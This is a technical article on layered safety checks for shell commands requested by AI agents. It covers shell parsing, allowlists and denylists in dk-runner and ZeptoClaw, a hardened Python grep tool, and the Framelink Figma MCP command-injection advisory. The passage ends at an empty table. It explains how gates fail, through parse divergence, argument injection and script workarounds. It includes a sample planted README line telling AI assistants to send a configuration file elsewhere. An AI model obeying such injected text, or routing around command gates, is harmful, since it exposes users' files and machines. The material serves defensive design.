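# Layered checks on shell commands issued by AI models

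## How a model's request becomes a running command

A language model produces text. To let it act on a computer, developers connect it to a host program that reads the model's requests, carries them out and returns the results. The combination is usually called an AI agent. Many agents, especially those that write software, can run shell commands. A shell is a program, such as Bash, that interprets a line of command text and starts the programs it names. A command can run a project's tests, but it can also delete the project or send its contents to a stranger, so developers put checks between the request and its execution. The command gate is the code that decides whether to run a requested command, ask a person to approve it or refuse it, and it often applies several checks in a row. What happens to the text between the model and the running program determines what each check catches and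 whether a second check catches anything the first missed.

### The request and the host program

Suppose that the user of a coding agent wants a file listing the project's tests. The model responds with a tool call, a structured message that picks one of the tools on offer and supplies its inputs. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, part of the documentation for developers who build on that company's Claude models, the call consists of an identifier, the name of the tool and an input object. Here the tool is a Bash session, and the input holds a single string:

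`cd "$PROJECT" && ls tests/test_*.py > test-list.txt`

The command goes to the project's folder and, if that works, lists the Python files in `tests` whose names begin with `test_` and saves the list.

A model requests a shell command by writing it as text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The host program extracts the command, runs it and returns the output in its next message to the model, which then either requests another command or finishes its answer. Most gates act after the host has extracted the complete command and before the command runs. According to Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the developer's application is responsible for the shell process, the time limit and the safety checks.

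The sample code in that documentation keeps one Bash process alive for the whole session. The host writes each command into the process, followed by an instruction to print a marker line that shows where the output ends. The current folder and the variables persist between commands. This is convenient for the model, but it makes commands harder for the gate to check, since the effect of each one depends on the commands before it. For example, the gate cannot tell whether `> test-list.txt` overwrites something valuable without knowing the current folder. A model may also return several calls at once. If the host approves them all before running the first, it judges the later ones against a state that the earlier ones are about to change.

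### What the shell does to the text

The POSIX standard for Unix-like systems (The Open Group, 2024) describes the shell's work as a fixed sequence of steps. The *Shell Operation* page of GNU's Bash manual gives practically the same sequence.

The shell first splits the text into tokens, which are either words or operators. The example has seven: `cd`, `"$PROJECT"`, `&&`, `ls`, `tests/test_*.py`, `>` and `test-list.txt`. Quotation marks remain part of the word at this stage, and they stop the characters between them from ending the word or starting an operator. Operators need no spaces around them, because an unquoted operator character ends the word before it. The shell then groups the tokens into two commands joined by `&&`, and the second runs only if the first succeeds.

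The shell then expands variables and patterns, replacing them with what they stand for. It expands each command just before running it. For `cd`, it replaces `$PROJECT` with the variable's value, say `/home/ana/weather app`. The double quotes keep this value in one piece; without them, the shell would split it at the space and give `cd` two arguments. By the time the shell expands the second command, it is in the project's folder, so it replaces the pattern with the matching file names there, `tests/test_rain.py` and `tests/test_wind.py`. A gate that expanded the pattern in advance, from the previous folder, might have gotten a different list.

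The shell expands each command in a fixed order. It first handles home-folder abbreviations, variables, command substitutions and arithmetic, from left to right. It then splits the unquoted results into separate fields, matches file-name patterns, and finally removes the quotation marks. Command substitution matters most to a gate because the shell runs the enclosed command and replaces the text with its output before the outer command receives its arguments. Substitution still happens inside double quotes, but not inside single quotes. A check that reads only the first word of a line will therefore miss a program run by a substitution later in the line.

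The order also helps the defender, because the shell identifies operators before it expands variables. A semicolon inside the value of `PROJECT` is therefore treated as part of a folder name and does not begin a new command. But if a host program pastes that value into the command text itself, the semicolon is already present when the shell looks for operators, and it can begin a new command.

After expansion, the shell carries out redirections before it starts `ls`. It opens `test-list.txt` for writing, creating the file if it does not exist and emptying it if it does, unless a session option prevents overwriting. It then removes the `>` and the file name from the argument list. `ls` itself only reads, but the shell writes to the disk, so a rule that treats `ls` as harmless would be wrong for this command line.

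The shell now determines what `cd` and `ls` refer to. A name without a slash can refer to a command built into the shell, a function defined earlier in the session, or a program file in one of the folders listed in the `PATH` variable. A function called `ls` would take precedence over the usual program. Aliases, which are user-defined abbreviations, can change the name earlier, during splitting. Normally, the shell runs `cd` itself and starts `ls` as a new process with two arguments, the paths of the two test files. That process receives no asterisk, quotation mark or `&&`. The shell waits for it to end and collects its exit status. The list went into the file, so the host has no output to return, and the model can tell the user that the file is ready.

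Characters that a shell treats as instructions instead of ordinary text are metacharacters. The Bash manual reserves the word for those that separate tokens, but the wider sense is common and more useful for describing gates. These are the main ones:

| Metacharacter | Ordinary use | Where it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Space, tab | Separate one word from the next | Splitting |
| `;` or a new line | End one command and begin another | Splitting |
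| `&&`, double vertical bar | Run the next command only if the last one succeeded, or only if it failed | Splitting |
| Single vertical bar (pipe) | Feed one command's output to another | Splitting |
| `&` | Run a command in the background | Splitting |
| `$` | Insert a variable's value or, with brackets, a command's output or a sum | Expansion |
| Backquote | Insert a command's output (older form) | Expansion |
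| `*`, `?`, `[ ]` | Match file names | Expansion |
| `~` | Stand for a home folder | Expansion |
| `'`, `"`, `\` | Make special characters ordinary | Splitting; removed at the end of expansion |
| `<`, `>`, `>>` | Read from a file, write to it, add to its end | Redirection |

The Open Group lists fifteen characters, including the space, tab and newline, that a writer must quote to use literally. It lists fourteen more that are special only in certain positions, and warns that a future version may widen those conditions. No flat list of bad characters will match these rules exactly. Such a list will also flag ordinary commands, because every row of the table has everyday uses, and the request to save a list of tests draws on six of them.

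Anthropic's documentation for the Bash tool includes a sample check that shows both difficulties. It splits the command with a Python library function and compares the first word with an allowlist of nine permitted commands, such as `ls`, `cat` and `grep`. It also refuses operators that stand as separate words, and any later word beginning with a dollar sign or backquote. If the text cannot be split, the check fails closed, meaning that it refuses the command. The plain command `ls tests/test_*.py` passes. The full request fails because `cd` is not on the list, and without the `cd` it would still fail on the `>`. The check would also block a pattern that the same documentation presents as normal work, running a test suite and then a coverage report, joined by `&&`. Some operators get through because the library function and Bash split text by different rules. Such a disagreement between gate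 and shell about which commands a text contains is called parse divergence. Anthropic describes the check as "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary", and advises developers to run the session in a container or virtual machine.

### Mistaken requests and injected ones

A gate has to handle more than "obvious mistakes". A model may make a mistake, such as confusing two folders and requesting the deletion of the wrong one, or writing a pattern that matches more files than the user meant. Harmful requests can also come from prompt injection, in which text from someone else steers the model into requests its user did not intend. The model might read that text in a web page, a project file or the output of an earlier command. For example, if a project's introductory notes contain a line telling AI assistants to send a configuration file to some address, a model that reads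 the notes to find the tests may act on that line as though the user had written it.

Requests caused by a model's mistake or by an attacker arrive in the same structured format, with no field for the motive. The model often adds an explanation ("I'll list the test files"), but this is poor evidence, since planted text that shaped the command may also have shaped the explanation. The gate therefore has to judge the command and its likely effects. A rule that protects a folder need not distinguish a mistake from an attack, because deleting the folder does the same damage either way.

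The difference between mistakes and injection matters when somebody tests the checks. Mistakes occur without regard to the checks, so a developer can learn from ordinary sessions roughly how many of them a check will stop. An attacker can study the check first and write the planted text to get past it, and may use a gap that no mistake would ever expose. A good record of stopping mistakes is therefore weak evidence that a check will stop injection.

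### Where a check can stand

The route from tool call to process offers five places for a check.

1. The tool's parameters. A Bash tool accepts any string, so a check at this point can establish little more than that a string is present. A narrower tool for listing files could accept a folder and a pattern in separate fields, and the host could then confirm that the folder lies inside the project.

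2. The command text. Here the gate has the whole line in front of it, redirections and all. But it has to split the line exactly as the shell will, and it lacks the values of variables and the output of substitutions, which do not exist yet.

3. The program name. An allowlist refuses or refers everything it does not contain. A denylist, which names what is forbidden, passes any program its author did not think of, and Anthropic recommends the allowlist for that reason. Either kind must cover every program that the line will start. Neither reveals what an approved program will be used for: `cat` prints a shopping list and a private key with equal ease.

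4. The arguments. These determine which files a program touches and which of its options are on. A value meant as data may begin with a hyphen, and the program may then read it as an option, a fault known as argument injection. Quoting is no cure, because the shell removes the quotation marks before the program receives the value. A host can also do without the shell and pass the program name and arguments to the operating system as separate items, an argument array, so that metacharacters lose their force.

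5. The running process. In a sandbox, the operating system limits the files and network addresses that a command can reach. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes such limits as applying to every Bash command and to the child processes it starts. The host can also cap memory and processor time, and kill a command that overruns its deadline.

Aliases, substitutions and surprising redirections cause much less trouble at the fifth place than at the first four, because only the first four require some prediction of what will happen once the process starts. But if the agent needs permission to edit the project, a file-access limit will also allow foolish deletions inside it, and only a check on the command itself might stop them.

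The standard argument for using several of these places at once is defence in depth. The most exact definition in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *defense-in-depth* comes from ISA/IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems. It defines the term as the use of multiple countermeasures in layers or steps, with technologies of different kinds, so that "attacks missed by one technology are caught by another". The difference in kind is essential to the definition. NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) likewise calls for successive barriers that are "diverse in nature", and recommends diversity to avoid common mode failures, in which one fault defeats several protections together. It adds that the drawbacks of diversity can outweigh its benefits.

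A second check adds protection only when it blocks a harmful command that the first check wrongly passed. If both checks have the same fault, both will pass the same harmful commands, and the second adds no protection against them.

In Anthropic's sample, the allowlist and the operator test both depend on the output of one splitting function. If that function leaves an operator inside a word, the operator test misses it and the allowlist never checks the program after the operator. A container around the session does not use the splitting function, so its limits still apply.

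## Text checks in sequence in the dk-runner validator

Anthropic's sample applies two tests to the command text, an allowlist and an operator test. The validator in dk-runner applies six tests. dk-runner is part of dkod, an open-source platform on which several AI agents edit the same code base at once. When an agent submits a set of changes for verification, dk-runner runs the project's checks on the changed code, and the agent can merge the changes if the checks pass.

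The agent does not normally write these commands. The project's maintainers can list them in a pipeline file. If there is no such file, dk-runner looks for a pipeline in its database, and if it finds none, it uses standard commands for the project type. The code in dkod's *dk_runner/runner.rs* reads the pipeline file from the main copy of the repository and ignores any version in the submitted changes, so an agent cannot rewrite the checks on its own work. An agent's edit to the file could still affect later runs once somebody merges it.

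dkod's *dk_runner/executor/process.rs* starts `sh` and passes it the approved command as one string, so every metacharacter has its usual effect. One of the developers' tests for that file runs `echo $DKOD_TEST` and checks that the variable's value comes back. The validator would reject this command because it contains a dollar sign.

### The tests in order

The checks are in dkod's *dk_runner/workflow/validator.rs*. The validator ignores whitespace at either end of a command, then applies the checks in order and stops at the first rejection. It checks every command in the pipeline before any of them runs, and a single rejection stops the whole pipeline.

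The validator rejects an empty command at once. A shell given an empty command exits successfully, and dk-runner counts a successful exit as a passed check, so a blank step would otherwise pass without testing anything.

The validator then looks for any of eighteen forbidden characters: the semicolon, ampersand, vertical bar, backquote, dollar sign, asterisk and question mark, the round, curly, square and angle brackets, and the tab, newline and carriage return. It ignores quotation marks, so a semicolon is still forbidden inside a quoted sentence. The developers do not explain why they forbid the tab, which only separates words, but the later tests search for literal spaces and would be less reliable if a command could use tabs instead.

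The validator next checks the command against a list of forty permanently denied prefixes, meaning the opening words of a command. They cover shells, programs that download files or open network connections, interpreters such as Python when the code to run is on the command line, and commands such as `cargo install` that fetch and build other people's software.

The fourth test searches the whole command for denied option strings. It defends against argument injection, because some permitted programs have options that make them start a different program or write their output to any folder. The developers list several spellings of the same option, since a program may accept the option's value after a space, after an equals sign or with nothing in between. They also deny web addresses and paths that lead to the parent folder, so that an installation command cannot fetch a package from a stranger's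 server or from outside the project. The test applies whichever program the command starts, so it refuses `echo See https://example.com` even though `echo` only prints its arguments.

Four commands, including `npm run lint`, each run a script that the project defines. The fifth test rejects these commands if any extra words follow, because the script might read those words as options or file paths.

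The allowlist comes last. By default it has nineteen permitted prefixes, such as `cargo test`, `pytest` and `go build`, plus the four commands that must stand alone. A prefix has to end where a word ends, so `pytest` does not admit a program called `pytest-exploit`. The allowlist ignores everything after the prefix, so it depends heavily on the metacharacter and option tests. Maintainers can write their own list in the pipeline file; in dkod's *dk_runner/workflow/types.rs*, an empty list means the default applies. A custom list replaces the default completely, so a project that lists only `eslint`, a JavaScript checker, can no longer run `cargo test`.

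The validator is a clear example of the design, but it does not yet provide evidence that the design works. The developers' own tests confirm how it treats several dozen chosen commands, but they do not measure how many harmful or harmless requests it stops in use. The software is also young, with more than sixty versions between 14 March and 21 April 2026 in the release list in dkod's *dk-runner 0.3.0* (2026).

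### Why a custom list cannot lift the permanent denials

Each test can refuse a command, but none can approve one early, so the order of the tests affects only which reason appears in the error message. An entry in a custom allowlist gets a command past the last test but doesn't affect the others.

The developers want this because custom entries can easily be too broad. A maintainer might add `python` so that the pipeline can run one script. That entry covers every command that begins with `python`, including one that passes Python new code on the command line, but the permanent denial of `python -c` still blocks that use. A maintainer may also copy a list from another project without much thought, or merge an agent's edit to the pipeline file without noticing it. The developers of shell-mcp, a program that offers shell commands to models, chose the same arrangement. They explain in *shell_mcp/safety.rs*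 that the fixed checks prevent a user from accidentally writing a rule that lets a dangerous command through.

With the default allowlist, however, dk-runner's permanent denials add no protection. Thirty-seven of the forty denied prefixes are not on that list, and the other three are Go commands with options that the next test refuses. The denials make a difference only in projects with a custom list, where they also block legitimate commands. For example, no setting allows a maintainer to run the download program `curl` to check that a test server has started. The obvious workaround is to put the call in a script and permit the script, but then the validator no longer checks the call.

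### Six requests

The table shows how the validator handles six requests with its default allowlist. The last column lists any later tests that would also have refused the command.

| Request | Command | First test to refuse it | Later tests that would refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test run | `pytest -v` | None | None |
| Two commands joined together | `cargo test && cargo clippy` | Metacharacters | None |
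| Forbidden program | `wget http://example.com` | Permanent denials | Option strings; allowlist |
| Unlisted program | `eslint src/` | Allowlist | None left |
| Permitted program with a denied option | `cargo build --target-dir /tmp/out` | Option strings | None |
| Permitted command that does the wrong thing | `pytest -v` | None | None |

Only the download request fails more than one test. The joined command begins with `cargo test`, so the allowlist would accept it whatever came after the `&&`, and only the metacharacter test stops it. The allowlist would also accept the `cargo build` command, which only the option test stops. The tests complement one another because each checks something the others don't.

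Two of the refused commands are harmless. `cargo clippy`, which checks Rust code for common faults, is on the allowlist, so the validator would accept the two halves of the joined command as separate steps. It would also accept the `eslint` request if a custom list included an entry for it.

The ordinary test run and the harmful one have the same command text. In the harmful case, the agent has changed a test file so that its clean-up step deletes the wrong folder. dk-runner copies the repository into a temporary folder, copies the agent's changed files over it, and runs `pytest`, which executes whatever code those files contain. Deleting part of the project affects only the copy, but deleting a folder in the user's home directory removes the real folder, because this executor doesn't restrict access to files or network addresses. It does withhold most environment variables, which protects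 an access key stored in one of them, and it stops waiting for a step that exceeds its time limit.

All six tests miss the deletion because they check only the text of the command, not the files it will execute. This is a common-cause failure, which NIST calls a common mode failure, and a seventh test on the same text would not help. The developers removed the build tool `make` from the default allowlist because its targets can run any shell command. Nearly every test runner can do the same, but a pipeline that couldn't run tests would have little purpose, so the remaining option is to limit the process itself.

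### What metacharacter rejection costs

The validator would reject the earlier request to save a list of test files because of its dollar sign. If the model replaced the variable with the folder's name, the validator would next object to the `&&`, then to the asterisk, and finally to the `>`, as the model removed each one.

The validator refuses some commands that developers routinely use. It refuses pipes, which they use to see only the last lines of a long test log, and redirects, which they use to save a coverage report to a file. It also refuses patterns that pick out files, as in `cargo test src/*.rs`. The checks apply to quoted text too. When `pytest` runs one test on several inputs, it gives each case a name such as `test_total[dry]`. A developer who wants to rerun that case puts the name in quotation marks so that the shell leaves the brackets alone, but the validator still refuses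 the command. It also refuses `echo "Finished (unit tests only)"`, although its developers permitted `echo` specifically for writing to logs.

A check's false-positive rate is the share of harmless commands it blocks, and for this test the rate depends almost entirely on the kind of work. dk-runner can tolerate these false positives because people write most of its commands in advance, and the pipeline gives them other ways to get the same result. Each command has its own step, so there is little need for `&&`. In a later version of dkod's *dk_runner/workflow/validator.rs*, a step can also specify the folder it runs in, so people no longer need the common practice of putting `cd` before the real command. The validator requires the folder to be a relative path with no references to a parent folder, which is much easier to check in a separate field than in the middle of a command line.

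A coding agent exploring an unfamiliar project has no prepared list of steps and constantly needs pipes. With shell-mcp, users are meant to put a piped command in a script and add the script to the allowlist. The pipe still works, but the gate checks only the script's name. If the agent can edit the script afterwards, the approval also covers whatever it adds. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead splits a joined command and checks each part.

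### Refusing, escaping or stripping

A gate that finds a forbidden character could also try to make the command safe, most crudely by stripping the character out. For example, `rm -r build/*` deletes the visible contents of the folder `build`, but without the asterisk it deletes the folder itself, along with any hidden files in it. Stripping can also join the letters on either side of the missing character into a word that an earlier test would have refused. In both cases the gate runs a command that nobody requested, and possibly one it never checked.

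Escaping keeps the character and adds quotation marks or backslashes so that the shell reads it as ordinary text. This works well for a single value in a known position. ZeptoClaw, an open-source personal AI assistant, escapes the values it inserts into plugins' command templates. According to ZeptoClaw's *Security*, the assistant wraps each value in single quotes and escapes any quotation marks inside it. However, quoting does not prevent argument injection.

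Escaping a complete command does not work, because some of its metacharacters are supposed to have their special meaning. If a gate escapes the `&&` in `cargo test && cargo clippy`, the shell runs one command instead of two and passes the ampersands to Cargo as an argument. Escaping only the unwanted operators would require the gate to identify which ones the user wanted, which is the original problem.

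Mistakes in this kind of repair are common enough that the standard description of command injection includes them. *CWE-77*, the entry on command injection in the GCVE vulnerability database, covers programs that neutralise special characters incorrectly as well as programs that do not try to neutralise them. About 6,000 recorded vulnerabilities refer to the entry, but the total does not show how many are of each kind.

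Refusing a command is easier to get right than escaping it, because the text either runs as written or doesn't run, and the gate never has to predict the effect of its own edits. The error message can also help the model correct the command. dk-runner's message names the offending character, and shell-mcp's suggests writing a script. Retrying takes time, and the gate has to apply every test to the new version. Refusal still seems the better choice for whole commands, with escaping kept for values whose place in the command is fixed.

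### ZeptoClaw's denylist as a second line

The model in ZeptoClaw writes shell commands during a conversation, so its developers could hardly list them all in advance. In version 0.6.2 they turned the denylist on and the allowlist off by default, the opposite of dkod's defaults. The denylist contains patterns for actions such as wiping a disk or sending a downloaded file straight into a shell, and the names of sensitive files such as private keys. Most pipes and redirections pass, as does any program the patterns do not cover.

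The developers write in a source comment, "A blocklist can never be exhaustive", and name container isolation or the approval gate as the primary boundary. A container gives the command a separate file system in which only the user's workspace is visible. The approval gate holds requests to use chosen tools until a person confirms them. dkod's developers also describe their permanent denials as defence in depth, but these support an allowlist that reads the same text. The definition from industrial control systems requires protections of different kinds, so a container behind a denylist fits it much better than two checks on the same text.

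ZeptoClaw's comments also record four faults, since fixed, that support this modest view of the denylist. The optional allowlist once checked only the first word of a command, so a second command joined to a permitted one went unexamined. Strict mode now refuses joined commands. That mode also used to permit every command when the allowlist was empty, but it now blocks them all. One pattern missed its target when extra options came first, and it now catches those cases too. Wildcards in a file name could conceal a protected path, so the path check now compares wildcards with the protected names.

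For the version-control program Git, ZeptoClaw's developers use canonicalisation, which means rewriting a command into one standard form before checking it. ZeptoClaw removes Git's general options so that the operation's name comes directly after `git`, then compares its patterns with both the original and the shortened command. This handles many spellings at once, but only for Git. The developers' tests still include a spelling of one destructive command that the patterns let through, with a note that it is less common. They can accept such a gap if a container limits what the command can reach, whatever its spelling. The source contains no figures for how often the patterns succeed, but experiments on another checker, the CARE verifier, measure detection by pattern rules.

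All this depends on the primary boundary being switched on. According to the ZeptoClaw security guide, users start container isolation with a command-line option, and the approval gate has its own setting. But in its description of version 0.9.2, the project says that every layer on its list, including the approval gate, runs by default. Anyone who installs the assistant should check which is true of their copy. Without a container or an approval step, the default protection for shell commands is mostly the denylist, which its developers call incomplete.

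## Argument checks and no shell in a file-search tool

dk-runner and ZeptoClaw both have to judge a complete line of shell text. A developer who knows in advance what the model will need can offer a narrower tool that never accepts a command line. The model fills in a few fields, and the host program checks each one and builds the command itself. File search is a good candidate, since coding agents search constantly and the whole tool fits in a short Python function.

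The function runs `grep`, a standard program that prints the lines in which it finds a given piece of text. The model supplies a pattern, which is the text to look for, a folder inside the project, and a limit on the number of matching lines per file. A careless first version would be:

```python
def search(pattern, folder, limit):
    command = f"grep -rnF -m {limit} {pattern} {folder}"
    return subprocess.run(command, shell=True, capture_output=True, text=True)
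```

The options make `grep` search subfolders, number the lines and treat the pattern as plain text. The function pastes the model's values into a string and passes it to a shell, which interprets any metacharacters in those values. The function also fails on harmless requests, such as a search for `total rain`. The shell splits the phrase, so `grep` looks for `total` in the chosen folder and in a file called `rain`.

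This is a textbook case of command injection. *CWE-78*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, distinguishes it from the cruder fault of letting an outsider choose which program runs. Here the developer always means to run `grep`, but a value can add a second command after it.

The usual first advice is to avoid running external programs. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, puts this at the top of its *OS Command Injection Defense Cheat Sheet*, and MITRE agrees. Python could open and search the files itself. But OWASP overstates the safety of library functions when it says they "cannot be manipulated to perform tasks other than those it is intended to do". A function that opens files will open the wrong one if it gets the wrong path, so the tool has to check the folder either way. The tool below still uses `grep` because it is fast on large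 projects and because many programs that agents need have no library equivalent.

### Types and lengths

The new checks go at the top of the function, ahead of anything that starts a process.

```python
    if type(pattern) is not str or type(folder) is not str or type(limit) is not int:
        raise ValueError("pattern and folder must be text, limit a whole number")
    if not (1 <= len(pattern) <= 100 and 1 <= len(folder) <= 200 and 1 <= limit <= 50):
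        raise ValueError("value too short, too long or out of range")
```

The tool definition the host sends to the model can state each field's type, but the host should still check the types of the values it receives. Python ignores type annotations when a function runs, so they don't perform this check. The code compares exact types because Python otherwise counts `True` as an integer.

MITRE's *CWE-88*, the entry on argument injection, advises developers to convert a value to its expected type and then check its range. The limit field needs little protection beyond these two steps. A whole number between 1 and 50 cannot contain a semicolon, and the lower bound excludes negative numbers, whose minus sign a program might read as the start of an option.

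Text arguments need more checking. A minimum length rules out an empty pattern, which would match every line and make the tool return much of the project to the model. A maximum length stops the model from pasting a whole file into the field by mistake. Neither limit does much against an attacker, since a harmful value can be very short.

### Matching the whole value

A regular expression is a compact description of a set of strings. The tool has one for each text field:

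```python
PATTERN = re.compile(r"[A-Za-z0-9_. -]+")
FOLDER = re.compile(r"[A-Za-z0-9_.][A-Za-z0-9_./-]*")

    if not PATTERN.fullmatch(pattern) or not FOLDER.fullmatch(folder):
        raise ValueError("unexpected character")
```

The pattern may contain only unaccented letters, digits, underscores, full stops, spaces and hyphens. The folder may contain slashes but no spaces, and may not begin with a slash or a hyphen. This is a character allowlist, an approach MITRE calls "accept known good".

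It works only if the expression has to match the whole value. Python offers three functions that look interchangeable, and two of them accept a partial match:

```python
re.match(r"[a-z]+", "rain & snow")       # succeeds, having found "rain"
re.search(r"[a-z]+", "2026: rain")       # succeeds, having found "rain"
re.fullmatch(r"[a-z]+", "rain & snow")   # fails
```

The expression `[a-z]+` describes one or more lower-case letters. `match` looks for them at the start of the value and ignores whatever follows, while `search` accepts them anywhere. Both check only that the value contains something acceptable, which is true of almost any value. The mistake is easy to make. Python's documentation compared only `match` and `search` until Singh (2022), in *GH-98906 re module*, added `fullmatch`.

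The older remedy is to put `^` at the start of the expression and `$` at the end. In Python, however, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so `^[a-z]+$` accepts `rain` followed by a line break. `grep` treats a line break inside its pattern as a separator between two patterns. The second pattern here is empty and matches every line, which the minimum length was supposed to prevent.

Expressions can also be too strict by accident. One of the corrected examples in CWE-88 requires a file name to start with a letter, digit or underscore, followed by at least one more character, so it rejects a file called `a`. A developer should test an expression on ordinary values as well as bad ones.

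### Finding out where a folder really is

A folder path can match the expressions and still lead outside the project. `tests/../..` contains only permitted characters, but each `..` stands for the parent folder, so the path leads out of the project. A symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another location, can also lead outside with no dots in its name. The tool has to work out the folder's real location and check that it is inside the project.

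```python
ROOT = Path("/home/ana/weather app").resolve(strict=True)

    target = (ROOT / folder).resolve(strict=True)
    if not target.is_relative_to(ROOT):
        raise ValueError("folder is outside the project")
```

`resolve` canonicalises the path by making it absolute, removing every `..` and following links. With `strict=True` it raises an error when the folder does not exist, so the check fails closed. `is_relative_to` then compares the two paths one folder name at a time. Comparing them as strings would bring back the partial match, since `/home/ana/weather app old` is a different folder but begins with the same characters as the project's path.

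MITRE recommends canonicalising a value before validating it, and validating after the program has combined data from several sources. The containment test does both, and the path it examines is the joined one. The tool must then pass `target` to `grep`, not the text the model sent, or it would search a path it had never tested. MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice, because the second decoding can produce dangerous characters after the check. The host decodes the model's message once, and this function doesn't decode it again.

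An agent with another tool that can create links might replace a folder with a link after the containment test and before the search. Code in the function cannot fully prevent `grep` from then searching outside the allowed folder, but a sandbox can. The test also misses links deeper inside the folder, but these are less of a problem because GNU `grep` follows them only with `-R`, not with `-r`.

The other limit is that the project itself may contain secrets. If a configuration file in the project holds an access key, the tool will search it like any other file. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* advises developers to keep secrets out of the project tree altogether, which is more reliable than giving each tool a list of sensitive file names.

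### A fixed program and an argument array

The tool can now build the command without a shell.

```python
GREP = "/usr/bin/grep"

    args = [GREP, "-rnF", f"--max-count={limit}", pattern, str(target)]
    return subprocess.run(args, stdin=subprocess.DEVNULL,
                          capture_output=True, text=True, timeout=10)
```

No field lets the model name a program, which prevents an outsider from choosing what to run. Using the full path to `grep` also matters, because the first version would have run the first program of that name in the `PATH` folders.

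The list is an argument array. Python's *subprocess* module never calls a shell unless the developer requests one, according to the security section of its documentation, as quoted by aldwinaldwin (2019) on Python's bug tracker. `total rain` now arrives as one argument. `rain; snow` would too if the regular expression allowed it, and `grep` would search for that text, including the semicolon.

A command passed as a list can still run through a shell in two ways. First, the developer can request a shell, as Sun (2017) points out in *Explain why it is recommended to pass args as a string*. On Unix, Python then gives the shell only the first item as its command, and the remaining items become variables of the shell. This tool would run `grep` with no arguments and fail, but a tool whose first item contained a model's value would be open to injection again. Second, the program named in the first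 item may itself be a shell. MITRE's examples include a Java program that calls a function which normally runs one command at a time, but uses it to start the Windows command interpreter, which accepts several.

Once the tool passes arguments as an array, the developer can reconsider the regular expression that checks the search pattern, since it rejects ordinary code searches such as `total(` and `rain > 0`. MITRE describes the same problem with email subject lines, where a semicolon is legitimate and removing it changes what the user wrote. For this reason, MITRE ranks proper quoting and escaping above input validation, and on Unix an array makes quoting unnecessary.

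The developer could therefore accept every printable character. The tool would become far more useful, but the expression would no longer stop an injection if a colleague later went back to running the command as a shell string. Accepting every printable character still seems right for a code search, because a model that cannot find a function call with this tool will use a general Bash tool if it has one, and the gate will then have to check a whole command line.

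### Values that look like options

Suppose a developer asks where the project mentions `--help`. The model puts `--help` in the pattern field, and the value passes every check so far. `grep` receives it as a separate item, treats it as an option and prints its help text, which the model may mistake for search results. This is argument injection, even though no attacker is involved. The array prevents a value from becoming a second command, but `grep` can still treat that value as an option.

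An attacker would pick a more harmful option. For example, MITRE notes that the file-finding program `find` has an option that runs another program. MITRE also lists a fault in a Python dependency manager that avoided command injection when it called Git but accepted values beginning with a hyphen. This could have let an attacker run code.

CWE-88 works through a smaller example, a Perl program that lists a file after checking that its name contains only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. A name that begins with a hyphen passes the check and changes what the listing program does. MITRE suggests doing the listing without an external program, forbidding a hyphen as the first character, or adding a marker that ends the options. Forbidding the hyphen suits the folder field, but in the pattern field it would block the search for `--help`. The pattern needs the marker, which is a pair of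 hyphens:

```python
    args = [GREP, "-rnF", f"--max-count={limit}", "--", pattern, str(target)]
```

Under The Open Group's utility conventions (2013), a program should treat everything after the `--` marker as an operand (a value to work on), even if it begins with a hyphen. The current POSIX standard requires this even of most standard programs that take operands but have no options. The Open Group explains that a particular system may add its own options, and callers need a way to keep their values from being read as options. A developer who finds no dangerous option in today's manual therefore still has reason to use the marker.

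It also protects the last argument. The conventions put options before operands, but the Linux Standard Base notes that GNU programs also accept options after them by default, so `ls . -a` lists hidden files.

The marker works together with a fixed set of options, which the function writes itself. The model has no field for adding others. If users want searches that ignore case, the developer can add a true-or-false field and have the function insert `-i` when it is true. A general command tool cannot be this strict, so ShellPlan relies on specifications of the permitted options for many utilities.

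### Programs that ignore the marker

Some programs treat the `--` marker differently. Under the POSIX description quoted in SuikaWiki's *--*, `echo` prints the two hyphens as ordinary text. Bash Hackers Wiki's *End of Options* lists `test`, which evaluates conditions in shell scripts, as another exception. The Open Group acknowledges that some standard utilities depart from its guidelines and leaves the details to their manual pages.

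`find` matters more here because a developer would probably choose it for a tool that searches by file name. It treats arguments as folders until one looks like part of a search condition. Conditions begin with a hyphen, so `find` can parse a folder name that begins with a hyphen as a condition, and the `--` marker does not reliably prevent this. A full path does, because it begins with a slash, and the containment test already produces one. Putting `./` in front of a relative path also works.

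The marker can also fail when it comes right after an option that expects a value. An example on Python's bug tracker shows `diff`, which compares files, taking the marker as that value. The search tool avoids this by joining the limit to its option with an equals sign, so the option cannot take the next item as its value.

Many programs treat a single hyphen as a request for standard input, even after the marker. The full path also protects the folder field from this. Where a program has no dependable marker, MITRE suggests keeping values off the command line by supplying them through a file or standard input, if the program allows it. Before relying on any of these methods, a developer can create a file called `-hello` and check whether the program treats `-hello` as a filename.

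### A repair in a published tool server

Framelink Figma MCP Server gives models access to files in Figma, a design program, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-gxw4-4fc5-9gr5* (2025) describes a command injection vulnerability in the server, also listed as CVE-2025-53967.

The server normally fetched designs with a JavaScript function, without using a shell. If that request failed, the server built a command for the download program `curl` as a string that included a value from the tool call, and ran it through a shell. Prompt injection could therefore lead a model to pass a value that ran another command on the server's machine.

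The developers fixed the fault in version 0.6.3 by replacing the function that starts a shell and adding input validation. The new function takes the arguments as an array and runs the command without a shell. Validation can stop a malformed value from changing the address that `curl` requests.

*CVE-2025-53967 Detail* (2025), in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), classifies the weakness as an unprotected alternate channel, which fits the fallback well. Developers who test a tool while the network is working may never run the code that handles a failed request, so they need to look for every place where the program starts a process. Zero Day Initiative's *Framelink Figma MCP Server fetchWithRetry Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) later gave a second identifier to a fault in the same function. It refers users to the same vendor advisory, so the two records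 probably describe one fault.

### Removing one check at a time

OWASP's command-injection sheet recommends separating the command from its arguments and validating the input as "two layers of defense". In the search tool, these layers only partly overlap. A common-cause failure is also possible, because a developer who wrote `match` instead of `fullmatch` in a shared helper function would weaken both regular-expression checks at once.

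The table uses the stricter expression for the pattern and removes one check at a time. Where it lists no remaining check, the only protection left is whatever limits the operating system places on the process.

| Check removed | What could go wrong | Checks that still hold |
|---|---|---|
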